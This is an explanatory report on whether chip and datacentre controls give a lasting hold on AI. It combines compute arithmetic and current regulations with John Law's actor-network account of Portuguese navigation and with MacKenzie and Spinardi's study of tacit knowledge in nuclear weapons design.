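# Heterogeneous engineering and AI compute: are chip and datacentre controls a durable point of intervention?

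## Weights, chips and datacentres: what the dispute is about

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI through the hardware it runs on. Governments restrict who may buy advanced chips, require licences for some datacentres that rent those chips out, and write laws that apply only to AI models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. In October 2022, the United States barred Chinese organisations from buying the chips most relevant to AI, and most of the other rules are newer.

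Supporters of chip and datacentre controls think hardware gives governments a lasting hold on AI. Critics answer that the finished model is what matters, and that it is a file people can copy. The sociologist John Law studied an older, more general form of this question. He used the term heterogeneous engineering for building a technology by fitting people, machines, skills, texts and natural forces into one working network. If AI is built this way, whoever can withhold a vital part of the network has power over the whole, but whether that power lasts depends on how people make and run AI models.

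### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. A weight is the strength of one connection, stored as a number. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. Apart from the weights, running a model takes only a fairly short program that specifies the order of the multiplications and additions.

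Training sets a network's weights, starting from arbitrary numbers. A program feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts the next token. The program compares the prediction with the real text, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A second stage, post-training, refines the result with less computation and much more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

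Inference means running a trained model. The weights stay fixed while the network answers a question one token at a time. Newer "reasoning" systems write out long intermediate working before they answer, so each question takes more compute than it used to.

Training and inference both use compute, which can mean the computing work or the hardware that does it. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

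### Counting the work

For language models of the usual design, a rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the weights. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four: two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to work out how the weight should change. In models that activate only part of their network for each token, only the active weights count.

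Qwen3-8B is a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists it at 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. The rule of multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves out some of the work that long texts require, but the error is usually modest. For Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

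One can also estimate the figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the Llama model, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations a second. Erben and colleagues put the share that developers achieve in practice at between 20 and 60 per cent. At 40 per cent, Meta's cluster would need about 67 days for 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a single H100 would need about 3,000 years. Developers therefore need thousands of chips to train such a model in a practical time, which gives hardware controls a target.

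The same arithmetic applies to inference, but the total depends on how much the model is used. Running a model takes only the forward pass, about two operations per weight for each token, compared with six in training. A model therefore has to process three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before inference has taken as much compute as training. For Qwen3-8B that is over 100 trillion tokens. No single user will ever approach that number, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could. Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already took up most AI compute.

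The file containing a model's weights is small. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which an ordinary hard drive can hold.

### Chips, datacentres and the rules on them

In this report, an AI chip is a high-end processor designed for AI work in datacentres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. GPUs are also good at running neural networks because both tasks require very many simple calculations at the same time. The chips in phones and gaming computers can do the same calculations, but more slowly and with poorer connections to other chips.

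A datacentre is a building or group of buildings full of networked computers, with the power and cooling to keep them running. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together. In July 2024 the company xAI had 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis.

Chip controls are rules on who may buy, make, rent or service AI chips and the machines that make them. The best-known are the American export restrictions of 2022, which covered both chips and chipmaking equipment. Datacentre controls are rules that register, inspect, license or limit the sites where the chips run. For example, a US executive order of October 2023 required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power to the government. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single datacentre, about what 100,000 H100s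 can do at full speed.

The difference matters because a company can use a chip without owning it. A Chinese developer that cannot import H100s may still be able to rent time on them in another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security acted to restrict this. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipment. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in datacentres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion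 for qualifying American-owned buyers. The remote-access provision falls into both categories, because it is legally an export control on chips, but whether it applies depends on what a datacentre does for its customers.

### Compute thresholds in law

Other laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, without restricting the hardware itself. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

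California set its threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish a report on each one they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law therefore uses compute to decide which developers it covers, but also treats the weights as something to protect.

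By these measures, Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Most models fall far below both. *Thomson* (2026) reports that the larger of two models used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold, over about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

The total depends partly on choices about what to count. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the Act, accepts estimates within 30 per cent. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples they discard. They need not count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a "parent" model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model's figure can therefore leave out a large training run that gave the model much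 of its ability.

The thresholds also become outdated quickly. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) counted three or four models above 10^25 FLOP. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited projections of hundreds by 2026. Both laws allow for this. The Commission must amend its threshold when technology makes that necessary, and a Californian agency must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

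### The dispute

One side holds that AI capability depends on a material network. A model works only while chips run, power and cooling arrive, and engineers replace what breaks. The next model will need more of all of these, so control over a scarce part of the network gives control over what AI can do. The other side holds that capability sits in the weights. Once training ends, the expensive part is over, every copy of the file is as good as the original, and restricting chips cannot remove the capability. Both sides accept that trained models are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues, who argue for governing compute, describe models as intangible goods that are easy to share, but argue that hardware is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Bengio and colleagues, who take no side on policy, note that websites can take down a released model but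 cannot recall the copies. The dispute is therefore over how much the weights can do without the network, and for how long. Some people reject these terms because they think computing power is already too abundant and too widely held for anyone to control.

### What "durable" can mean

A control is durable if it still works years later. Whether chip and datacentre controls are durable could depend on any of five conditions, and people who argue about durability often have different ones in mind.

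The condition that gets the most attention is that frontier models, the most capable of their time, continue to need enormous amounts of compute to make. Erben and colleagues describe two ways this could fail. Developers might stop training larger models and get their gains from cheap post-training of old ones, or better algorithms might cut the need for compute faster than budgets grow. In 2025 they saw no sign of the first and thought the second was the more pressing worry. Even if the condition holds, Heim and colleagues concede that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, so compute controls can hold back newcomers only at the leading edge while last year's abilities spread.

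Compute might also stay necessary for using models at scale, whatever happens to training, because somebody who has downloaded or stolen the weights still has to run them. This would constrain a state that wants a million AI workers, and so needs datacentres, far more than a person who wants dangerous instructions, which take only a few thousand tokens to generate.

The controls also depend on who makes the chips. Heim and colleagues point out that a few firms, often just one, dominate several steps of production. But a second supply chain could grow up outside the controls. The governments that now restrict compute would then no longer be able to do so, even if AI needed as much of it as ever.

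Large-scale use must also stay visible. Today a big training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, usually in one place. The datacentre operator can see how many chips a customer uses, when they use them, and how much internet traffic they generate. These patterns tend to differ between training and inference, so the operator can often guess which one a customer is doing without reading their data. If developers could spread the work thinly over many sites, a regulator might not notice it, even if every chip came from a known seller.

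The last condition, which has little to do with technology, is that someone keeps enforcing the rules. That takes officials, money, cooperation from other countries and a government that still wants the policy. The American order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, as well as large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, though nothing about the chips had made it unworkable. The rule of November 2026 restored licence requirements on chip exports to three groups of countries.

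## John Law's account of how technologies are built and kept working

John Law wanted to know why some arrangements that look solid collapse quickly while others last for decades. He opened *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network* (Law, 1992) with the Soviet Union and the American bank Continental Illinois, both of which had collapsed, and asked how anyone had come to take either for granted. He thought that organisations, machines and even people last only while a mixed set of parts stays in place, and that keeping it there takes work. This is the central claim of actor-network theory, Law's school of sociology. Its members, among them Michel Callon and Bruno Latour in Paris, explain people, machines and institutions as effects of networks that contain objects, texts and natural forces as well as humans.

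### Between social constructivism and the history of systems

Law worked out much of this by studying ships. In *Technology and Heterogeneous Engineering* (1987), he asked why technologies settle into stable forms, and why those forms rather than others. Two groups of scholars already had answers. The first, social constructivists, start from the premise that nature leaves designers a choice. Different social groups want different things from a bicycle or an airliner, and they argue until one group imposes its design on the rest, which constructivists call closure. They explain the design by what each group wanted and what resources it could bring to the argument.

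The historian Thomas Hughes instead studied people who built whole systems, such as Thomas Edison. To sell electric light, Edison had to compete with the price of gas, persuade politicians to allow a power network, make transmission cheaper and find a bulb filament with high electrical resistance. These were all parts of one problem, so Edison could not have solved the scientific part and left the economics to someone else. For example, a high-resistance filament draws less current for the same power, which wastes less energy in the wires and makes the light cheaper.

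Law sided with Hughes, arguing that social interests may well decide the form of a technology, but that a researcher has to establish this case by case because a wind or a price is sometimes harder to change than any group of people. He added conflict to Hughes's account, arguing that the parts of a network would mostly do something else if left alone, so whoever builds the network must keep watch over them or it will start to fall apart.

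Law defined technology as "a family of methods for associating and channeling other entities and forces", whether human or not. The heterogeneous engineer has to hold these entities and forces together in indifferent or hostile surroundings. The resulting system can do things that none of its parts can do alone. A galley, for example, combines planks, pitch, sailcloth and oarsmen into something that can cross the Mediterranean.

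### The galleys and the cape

In 1291 the brothers Ugolino and Vadino Vivaldi left Genoa in two galleys, heading for India by way of the Atlantic. No European saw them again. A typical galley was a warship about 125 feet long and 22 feet wide, driven by 150 to 200 men with the help of a sail. It was fast and easy to handle in sheltered water. But its large crew needed food and water, and the narrow hull had little room for stores, so a galley could not go far from land and fresh water.

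On the African coast this became critical at Cape Bojador, in the Sahara. The round trip from the last river was 1,600 kilometres, which a galley could just manage. Beyond the cape there was no fresh water, mist was common, and the current that had helped a ship southwards worked against it on the way home. Nobody knows what happened to the Vivaldis. Law guesses that the Atlantic broke their galleys back into the pieces from which Genoese shipbuilders had made them. He describes the ocean as one of two opponents in a trial of strength because he wanted to use the same vocabulary for storms and enemies.

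The cape remained a point of no return for more than a century. Law credits three innovations with changing that. Shipbuilders developed a vessel with both square and triangular sails that could use winds from many directions. It needed no rowers, so it could carry enough food and water for its smaller crew on a long passage. The magnetic compass, available in Christian Europe since the late twelfth century, let a master hold a course under cloud and out of sight of land.

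The last innovation was a route, a loop the Portuguese called the *volta*. Between Portugal and the Canaries, the trade winds and the current both come from the northeast, so the voyage out is easy and the voyage back along the coast is slow and difficult. At some unrecorded point, sailors began returning by way of the open ocean. They steered northwest, as close to the wind as the ship would go, and turned gradually north as the trade winds weakened, until they met the westerlies, which took them home. In Law's account, nobody could change the winds and currents, and ships and seamanship changed only slowly, but a master with the new ship and a compass could choose his course, so the Portuguese got past the obstacle by changing their course.

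To explore the coast further south they used the caravel, a light ship of less than 100 tons that could sail in shallow water and sailed well against the wind. Historians often call the caravel well adapted to its task. Law agrees, and he treats adaptation as a relation between the ship, with its crew and stores, and what it met on that coast. The ship, crew and stores could turn whatever they met there into controlled movement and still hold together.

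### Turning the stars into a latitude

As the loops grew longer, ships spent weeks with no landmark in sight. The Portuguese solved this by sailing north or south to the latitude of their destination, then east or west until they arrived. Pilots had to find their latitude at sea from the height of the sun or the Pole Star. Astronomers already knew how to do that, but few sailors understood astronomy.

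King John II convened a commission on the problem in 1484. Law (1986), in *On the Methods of Long Distance Control*, names four members: the royal physician, a churchman who had been a professor of astrology, the geographer Martin Behaim, and José Vizinho, a pupil of the astronomer Abraham Zacuto. Their achievement was mostly one of removal. The astrolabe of the universities was a brass computer for casting horoscopes and telling the time, among much else. The commission kept the sighting rule and the scale for reading an angle and threw out the rest. It supplied tables of the sun's declination, meaning how far north or south of the equator the sun stands on each day of the year. It also wrote rules that a pilot could follow without understanding them. One rule covers days when the sun is north of the equator and the noon shadow falls to the north:

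latitude = 90° − height of the sun at noon + declination

Suppose the noon sun stands 61 degrees above the horizon and the table gives a declination of 10 degrees. The pilot is at 90 − 61 + 10 = 39 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Lisbon. Subtracting the sun's height from 90 gives its angle from the point directly overhead, and adding the declination allows for the sun's distance from the equator. A pilot had to learn eight such rules, for different combinations of season, hemisphere and shadow. He also needed the latitudes of the places he was looking for. Portuguese ships had carried observers down the African coast with large wooden astrolabes to measure these latitudes, and by 1473 the list in Lisbon reached the equator.

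Mariners were the weakest part of the system. The stars were constant, and the tables and instruments lasted well enough once made, but only the most up-to-date sailors tried the new method. Columbus understood it imperfectly. Lisbon began to hold classes for pilots, but people were still complaining in the sixteenth century that many were inexpert.

### Guns and good fortune

Vasco da Gama sailed for India in July 1497 with four ships, 170 men and 20 cannons, and two of the ships came home. Muslim merchants ran the spice trade of the Indian Ocean and did not want a competitor. The Portuguese had to rely on them as translators in Calicut, on India's southwest coast, and the translators spread hostile rumours. The Portuguese concluded that they would need force. Their next expedition had thirteen ships and at least 1,000 men. When talks failed, the Portuguese destroyed Muslim vessels and bombarded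 the town, and da Gama used even more force on his second voyage. Portuguese guns were cast bronze, lighter than older cannons and less likely to explode, and Portuguese ships, built for the Atlantic, were sturdier than the ships they met.

Law rejects the view that the Portuguese won because they had better technology, which he calls technological determinism. The same ships and guns would have achieved much less against different opponents, and Law lists the circumstances that the Portuguese had not arranged. Nobody else had a well-armed fleet in the Indian Ocean, and the Chinese had withdrawn to their own coasts. A crown backed the Portuguese expeditions, while Muslim merchants traded on their own account. Many of the rulers who might have built a navy had little timber. On land, where local powers had cavalry and far more men, the Portuguese would have risked a crushing defeat.

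The case is limited as evidence. Law took his facts from other historians, and he admits that he inferred the sailors' reasoning where records were missing. He also chose a network that he already knew had succeeded, then explained why. The case shows that his vocabulary can describe such a history in detail, but it does not test whether anyone in 1480 could have used that vocabulary to predict who would win.

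### Knowledge, televisions and prison walls

Five years later, in the *Notes*, Law generalized the argument. He put "knowledge" in inverted commas because, he said, it always takes a material form. It exists as talk, papers and patents, or as skill in the hands of technicians. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which practised people have but nobody can fully write down. Other sociologists have made tacit knowledge central to the question of whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Producing knowledge also takes test tubes, microscopes, organisms and colleagues, which somebody has to bring together and keep together. Law applied this to himself, saying that without his computer, his books and his fellow sociologists he would be "something quite other" than a sociologist who produced knowledge.

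Law uses the term punctualisation to explain why the world seems full of single objects if everything is a network. When a network works smoothly enough, people treat it as one thing. A working television is a single object to its owner, but when it breaks it becomes a set of electronic components and a person who knows how to repair them. Many small businesses saw the Bank of Credit and Commerce International simply as a place to keep money until it collapsed and investigators found a tangle of criminal transactions. Punctualisation is useful because nobody could attend to every component of everything they use, but it also hides how much an object depends on until part of the network fails.

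Law calls durability "yet another relational effect, not something given in the nature of things". He accepts that some materials outlast others. Speech fades at once, writing lasts longer, and a building may stand for centuries, so putting an arrangement into solid form helps it last. But prison walls, in his example, hold the prisoners only while there are also guards. If the guards leave, the bricks are as hard as ever, but the prisoners have time to find a ladder or a hammer. A solid object may also acquire a new use when its surroundings change.

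This argument is about effects and is easy to overstate. Bricks resist a hammer better than cardboard does, with or without guards, but Law argues that the hardness of the bricks does not by itself determine how long a prison will work as a prison.

### Acting at a distance

A king in Lisbon who wanted pepper from Calicut had to influence events on the other side of the world. In *Visualisation and Cognition*, Latour (1986) proposed an idea about how people do such things, as he tried to explain the enormous effects of science without appeal to any single grand cause. He pointed to what he called immutable mobiles, which keep their form as they travel and which people can easily transport, accumulate and combine. Maps and printed tables are typical cases, since a figure in a table is the same in Lisbon and in Goa.

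The 1986 paper on long-distance control shows how this worked at sea. Law argues that the Portuguese relied on documents, devices and drilled people as envoys. His best example of a document is the table of declinations, which put the observations and calculations of generations of astronomers on a few sheets of paper that a ship could carry. The table served as "a kind of surrogate astronomer", so nobody had to take Vizinho or Zacuto to sea, and scribes and printers could make as many copies as the fleet needed.

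Law attributes some of the power of such a table to the work that went into its contents, and the rest to its use with an astrolabe, a seaworthy ship and a trained pilot. He makes the same point about the pilot, who was formidable on a ship with a cannon but "pathetically weak" when shipwrecked on a beach.

The ships had to survive far from home. The carrack, the big cargo vessel of the India route, had high wooden castles at each end from which its crew could fire on boarders. Its large hold let it stay thousands of miles from land for long stretches, and its small crew was an advantage on voyages that killed many sailors. Law interprets these features as ways of building the outside world into the ship in advance. The route worked for more than eighty years. He concludes that any system of long-distance control needs envoys that can travel, stay intact, exert force and come back to report.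 He adds that human envoys must also be loyal, since an agent who changes sides on arrival is worse than useless.

*Situating technoscience* (Law and Mol, 2001) specifies that the working relations between an immutable mobile's parts stay fixed as it moves. A ship on its way to Calicut changes position, but the relations between its hull, spars, sails and crew stay the same. If those relations change too much, it stops being a ship. Somebody therefore has to maintain them at both ends and along the way. An experiment that works in London will work in Gabon only if someone reproduces the London set-up there, which may be expensive.

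### How arrangements become hard to undo

Some arrangements are harder to undo than others, even if all are fragile, as Law's prison suggests. Callon tried to explain the difference in an essay for Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). He used "translation" to mean an act that defines what someone or something else is and does, as when a machine's design sets its operator's job. A translation is irreversible to the extent that people can no longer return to the point where it was one option among several, and that it shapes later choices.

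Neither is ever complete, and Callon held that every translation is reversible in principle, though reversing one can be very hard in practice. Where each part has ties to many others, nobody can change one without renegotiating the rest. A machinist trained on a machine cannot work without it, and the factory that owns the machine needs machinists. Standards make change harder still. Once everyone makes plugs to one pattern, a product with a different plug is at a disadvantage however good it is. A challenger has to undo the existing connections before making new ones, so how irreversible an arrangement is depends on how much effort and money that would take.

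*Redes tecno-económicas e irreversibilidad* (Callon, 2001), a Spanish translation of the French version of the essay, begins with a paradox. Technology is one of the main things that close off options, because people become tied to systems and standards, an effect economists call lock-in. It is also a powerful source of new options, so lock-in is never quite final. This makes forecasts difficult, because the way out may be something that nobody has yet invented.

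### Things that last by changing

By 2001 Law had come to think that early actor-network theory relied too much on stability. He and the philosopher Annemarie Mol took up *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump. Mechanics of a Fluid Technology* (Mol and de Laet, 2000), a study of a hand pump that supplies clean water to villages in Zimbabwe. Mol and de Laet had found that in places that are hard to reach, an adaptable object may be stronger than a rigid one. Villagers replace broken parts with whatever they have, including pieces that do not seem to fit, and the pump differs from one village to the next. What counts as working also varies. International standards limit bacteria in the water, but most of the pumps never get a laboratory test, and people judge them by whether anyone falls ill.

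By the standards of the carrack, this is a network falling apart. Law and Mol argue that the pump spread because it did not depend on fixed relations. They call it a mutable mobile, an example of a fluid object. Such an object keeps its identity as it gradually changes, much as members of a family resemble each other without all sharing any single feature. Trying to hold every relation constant would make it more likely to fail.

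A fluid object still needs support. Redfield (2016), in *Fluid technologies*, revisited the study and noted that villagers choose the site, drill the hole and do the repairs, so the pump fails without maintenance and depends on a community that can organise it. The original study also assumed a young state successfully building itself up, and Zimbabwe's later history has been much less happy. Flexibility removes only the need for one exact set of parts and people. It therefore matters a good deal whether a technology is more like a carrack or a bush pump, but Law's later work offers no rule for telling in advance.

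### Objections

The best-known dispute is over treating humans and things alike. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) studied a controversy about the decline of scallops in a French bay and set himself the rule of not distinguishing in advance between the natural and the social. Law adopted a similar principle, generalised symmetry, under which a researcher uses the same type of explanation for every element of a network. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked this in 1992. *ANT Resource* (2000), Lancaster University's annotated bibliography of the school, summarises their position as the view that humans are different in kind because they have language. In the collection that Law edited, Steve Woolgar half-jokingly tried to take a computer's side, then raised the related difficulty that the person speaking for the machine is still a human author.

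Callon and Latour replied directly to Collins and Yearley. Law's own defence, in the *Notes*, is that symmetry is "an analytical stance, not an ethical position", and that nobody has to treat their friends as machines. He had also conceded in 1987 that nature enters his story only where the people building the network notice it. These points answer the moral worry and some of Woolgar's, but they are less help with a practical problem for systems of control. People, unlike winds, can study a network and change their behaviour to defeat it. The merchants of Calicut did something close to this, and so do smugglers and rival governments. Law can describe such behaviour, and he notes that builders do better when they anticipate how their materials will respond. But because his method starts by setting aside the difference between people and things, it does not draw particular attention to opponents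 who learn.

Another complaint is political. Langdon Winner (1993), in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, criticised scholars who explain how technologies arise but show "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice", including what new machines do to communities and everyday life. His target was social constructivism, from which Law had distanced himself, but the charge also applies to the Portuguese case. Law tells it from Lisbon's point of view, and the people bombarded in Calicut appear mainly as forces for the Portuguese to overcome. Susan Leigh Star made a similar point in 1991, observing that heterogeneous engineering is much harder for some people than for others.

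Law had already conceded much of this. In his introduction to the 1991 collection, he accepted that the accusation that his field had little to say about class, race or gender was at least partly fair. He argued that its methods could still help, because people who learn how an order was put together are less likely to think it inevitable. Winner had earlier claimed that artefacts have politics. Law agreed that they may, and said that how much is a question for research. Ten years later, he and Mol acknowledged that early actor-network theory had leaned towards a manager's view of the world. Others have tried to correct the fault from outside. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, combines close studies of particular designs with a political philosophy that draws on Marxism and the Frankfurt School.

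Hindsight is also a problem, because if we call a network strong only because it survived, its strength cannot explain its survival. The historian Edward Constant made a related criticism in 1999, arguing that studies of this kind stay too close to single cases to explain why engineering knowledge becomes more reliable over time. Law and Vicky Singleton replied that their work was less about construction than about performance, meaning the practices through which people bring a technology into being. That is a reasonable defence of the work as description, but making predictions would require evidence from other sources.

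### What this implies for controlling chips

Law wrote about ships, laboratories and lecture rooms, and applying his ideas to AI chips is this report's interpretation. His ideas give some support to people who want to govern AI through hardware. A model that answers questions on a phone is a good example of punctualisation, because its user notices the datacentre behind it only when something there fails. But Law's theory does not specify how quickly technologies fail. A prison may fail on the night the guards leave, while the route to India lasted for more than eighty years, and the theory cannot be used to predict which of these an AI system cut off from new chips would resemble.

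Model weights resemble the table of declinations. Both store the results of a huge amount of expensive work in a form that is cheap to copy, and neither does anything alone. The first similarity supports the view that capability sits in the weights, while the second supports controlling chips. But the work of King John's commission gives supporters of chip controls reason for concern. It simplified the instruments and rules until a half-educated pilot, rather than an astronomer, could use the table. AI developers can similarly try to reduce the hardware that a finished model requires, and if they succeed, the model will work in many more places.

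Law's account also cannot identify a chokepoint, meaning a part that someone can withhold and that others can neither replace nor do without. Every part of a network matters, but not every part is a chokepoint. Ships needed pitch and sailcloth, for example, but a monarch who refused to sell them would not have stopped anyone who could buy them from a neighbouring country. The closest the Portuguese case comes to a hardware shortage is the lack of timber among many rulers around the Indian Ocean. This shortage helped Portugal, but Portugal had not caused it, and it mattered as much as it did because no other power had an armed fleet in the area. Whether chips are a better chokepoint than timber depends on facts about the chip industry, namely who makes the chips, how many are already in use and how long a substitute would take.

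A chip control is also a network of this kind, made up of licence forms, customs officers, company lawyers, records of who bought what, and allied governments that agree to help. People speak of "export controls" as if they were one object, as they do of a television until it breaks. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access works only if someone in Malaysia or Brazil finds out who a datacentre's customer is and reports it truthfully. This is long-distance control in Law's sense, and it requires an inspector who can get in, remain loyal and come back with an accurate account. Portugal met the same requirements for decades with its pilots, whom it trained thoroughly at first and less so later. Law cites a historian, Rego, who even blamed the decline of Portuguese seafaring on that lapse in training.

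## The nuclear precedent: can a technology be uninvented?

John Law argued that a technology works only while people hold its network together. If he was right, a society that dismantled the network might lose the ability to make the technology, even if it kept all the instructions. The Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined this possibility for nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). They thought the conventional view, that nobody can uninvent the bomb, rested on a mistaken picture of what people need to know to build one. One group of American defence scholars who held that view had compared the bomb's discovery to that of fire.

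### Two kinds of knowledge

They defined explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store, copy and pass on "by impersonal means, such as written documents or computer files". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody could, so people cannot pass on all of it in documents or files. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write down how they do it. The idea of tacit knowledge came from the chemist Michael Polanyi. According to Dennis's 2013 article in a CIA journal, *The Less Apparent Component*, Polanyi wanted to show that science depends on personal skill that no state could take over.

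Explicit knowledge that exists in many copies will survive anything short of social catastrophe, but a tacit skill decays without practice and is lost if the last people who have it die without training successors. Someone might later recover it, as some archaeologists believe they have done with Stone Age flint-working. But this could be as hard as developing the skill the first time, and they would have no complete instructions to follow and no sure way of telling whether it was the same skill.

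MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that the tacit knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons might vanish if nobody designed or built one for about two generations. They called this uninvention, because a government that later wanted a weapon would, in a sense, have to reinvent it, even if it still had the drawings.

### Why Los Alamos grew to 3,000 people

An atomic bomb rapidly brings uranium or plutonium into a state in which a chain reaction can grow, with each splitting nucleus releasing neutrons that split others. A gun design does this by firing one piece of the material into another, while an implosion design uses a shell of high explosive to squeeze a core until it is dense enough. Physicists already understood the general idea well by April 1943, when Robert Serber lectured to the first recruits at the Los Alamos laboratory.

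Many of them expected the rest to be simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because once the plutonium existed the bomb itself would be "easy and obvious". Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

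Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical problems the physicists had underestimated. They had assumed they could get a gun from the army or navy, but no existing gun was both fast enough and light enough to go in a bomber, so they had to design one. Then, in the spring of 1944, they found that plutonium from reactors gave off many more stray neutrons than the tiny samples they had tested, so in a gun it would start reacting too early and fizzle. They abandoned the plutonium gun that July, which left implosion as the only way to use plutonium.

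Implosion needed a blast that pressed evenly on the core from every side, and nobody had ever needed such precision from explosives. The staff had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and they used more than 20,000 castings in 18 months of trials. The physicists' early theoretical work on implosion was too mathematical, and most of the simple physical intuition came from Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion.

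MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that some of the missing knowledge was explicit, such as the rate at which plutonium emits neutrons. The rest might have been textbook metallurgy and engineering that physicists happened not to know. They thought the historical record pointed to tacit skill, but the historians who compiled it had not been investigating whether the missing knowledge was tacit.

### What the designers said

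MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, mostly from Los Alamos and its Californian rival, Livermore. By the late 1980s design had become more routine, and designers relied on simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines, which they called codes. But they insisted the codes were not enough. One said the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers adjusted each code to match the results of past explosions, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it.

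Tests also left gaps in designers' knowledge. The blast destroyed nearby instruments almost at once, and a bomb with instruments inside it would not have worked. Designers therefore learned mostly about the total effect, which several different models could explain equally well. They filled the gaps with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and how age, temperature or a variation in manufacture would affect a weapon. They acquired it by working alongside senior colleagues. A newcomer with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, and one interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write a classified textbook and found the subject "too dynamic".

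The factories depended on judgement as well. In one process for bonding metals, no instrument matched the human eye at telling when a surface was clean. If a part had a scratch, a designer had to decide whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

These interviewees had a motive to stress judgement, because if people can learn it only through testing, that is a good argument against a test ban. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not argue that the codes were sufficient. A more serious limitation is that most of the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons whose performance could change sharply with small variations. Bulkier designs are less sensitive to such variations,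 so the interviews are weaker evidence about what a new nuclear state would need.

### Countries that had help

Later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than the original, even when they had help, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates. If all the knowledge were explicit, a country with a detailed design and enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for the chain reaction) should be able to build a bomb fairly easily.

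| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |
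| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times more. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

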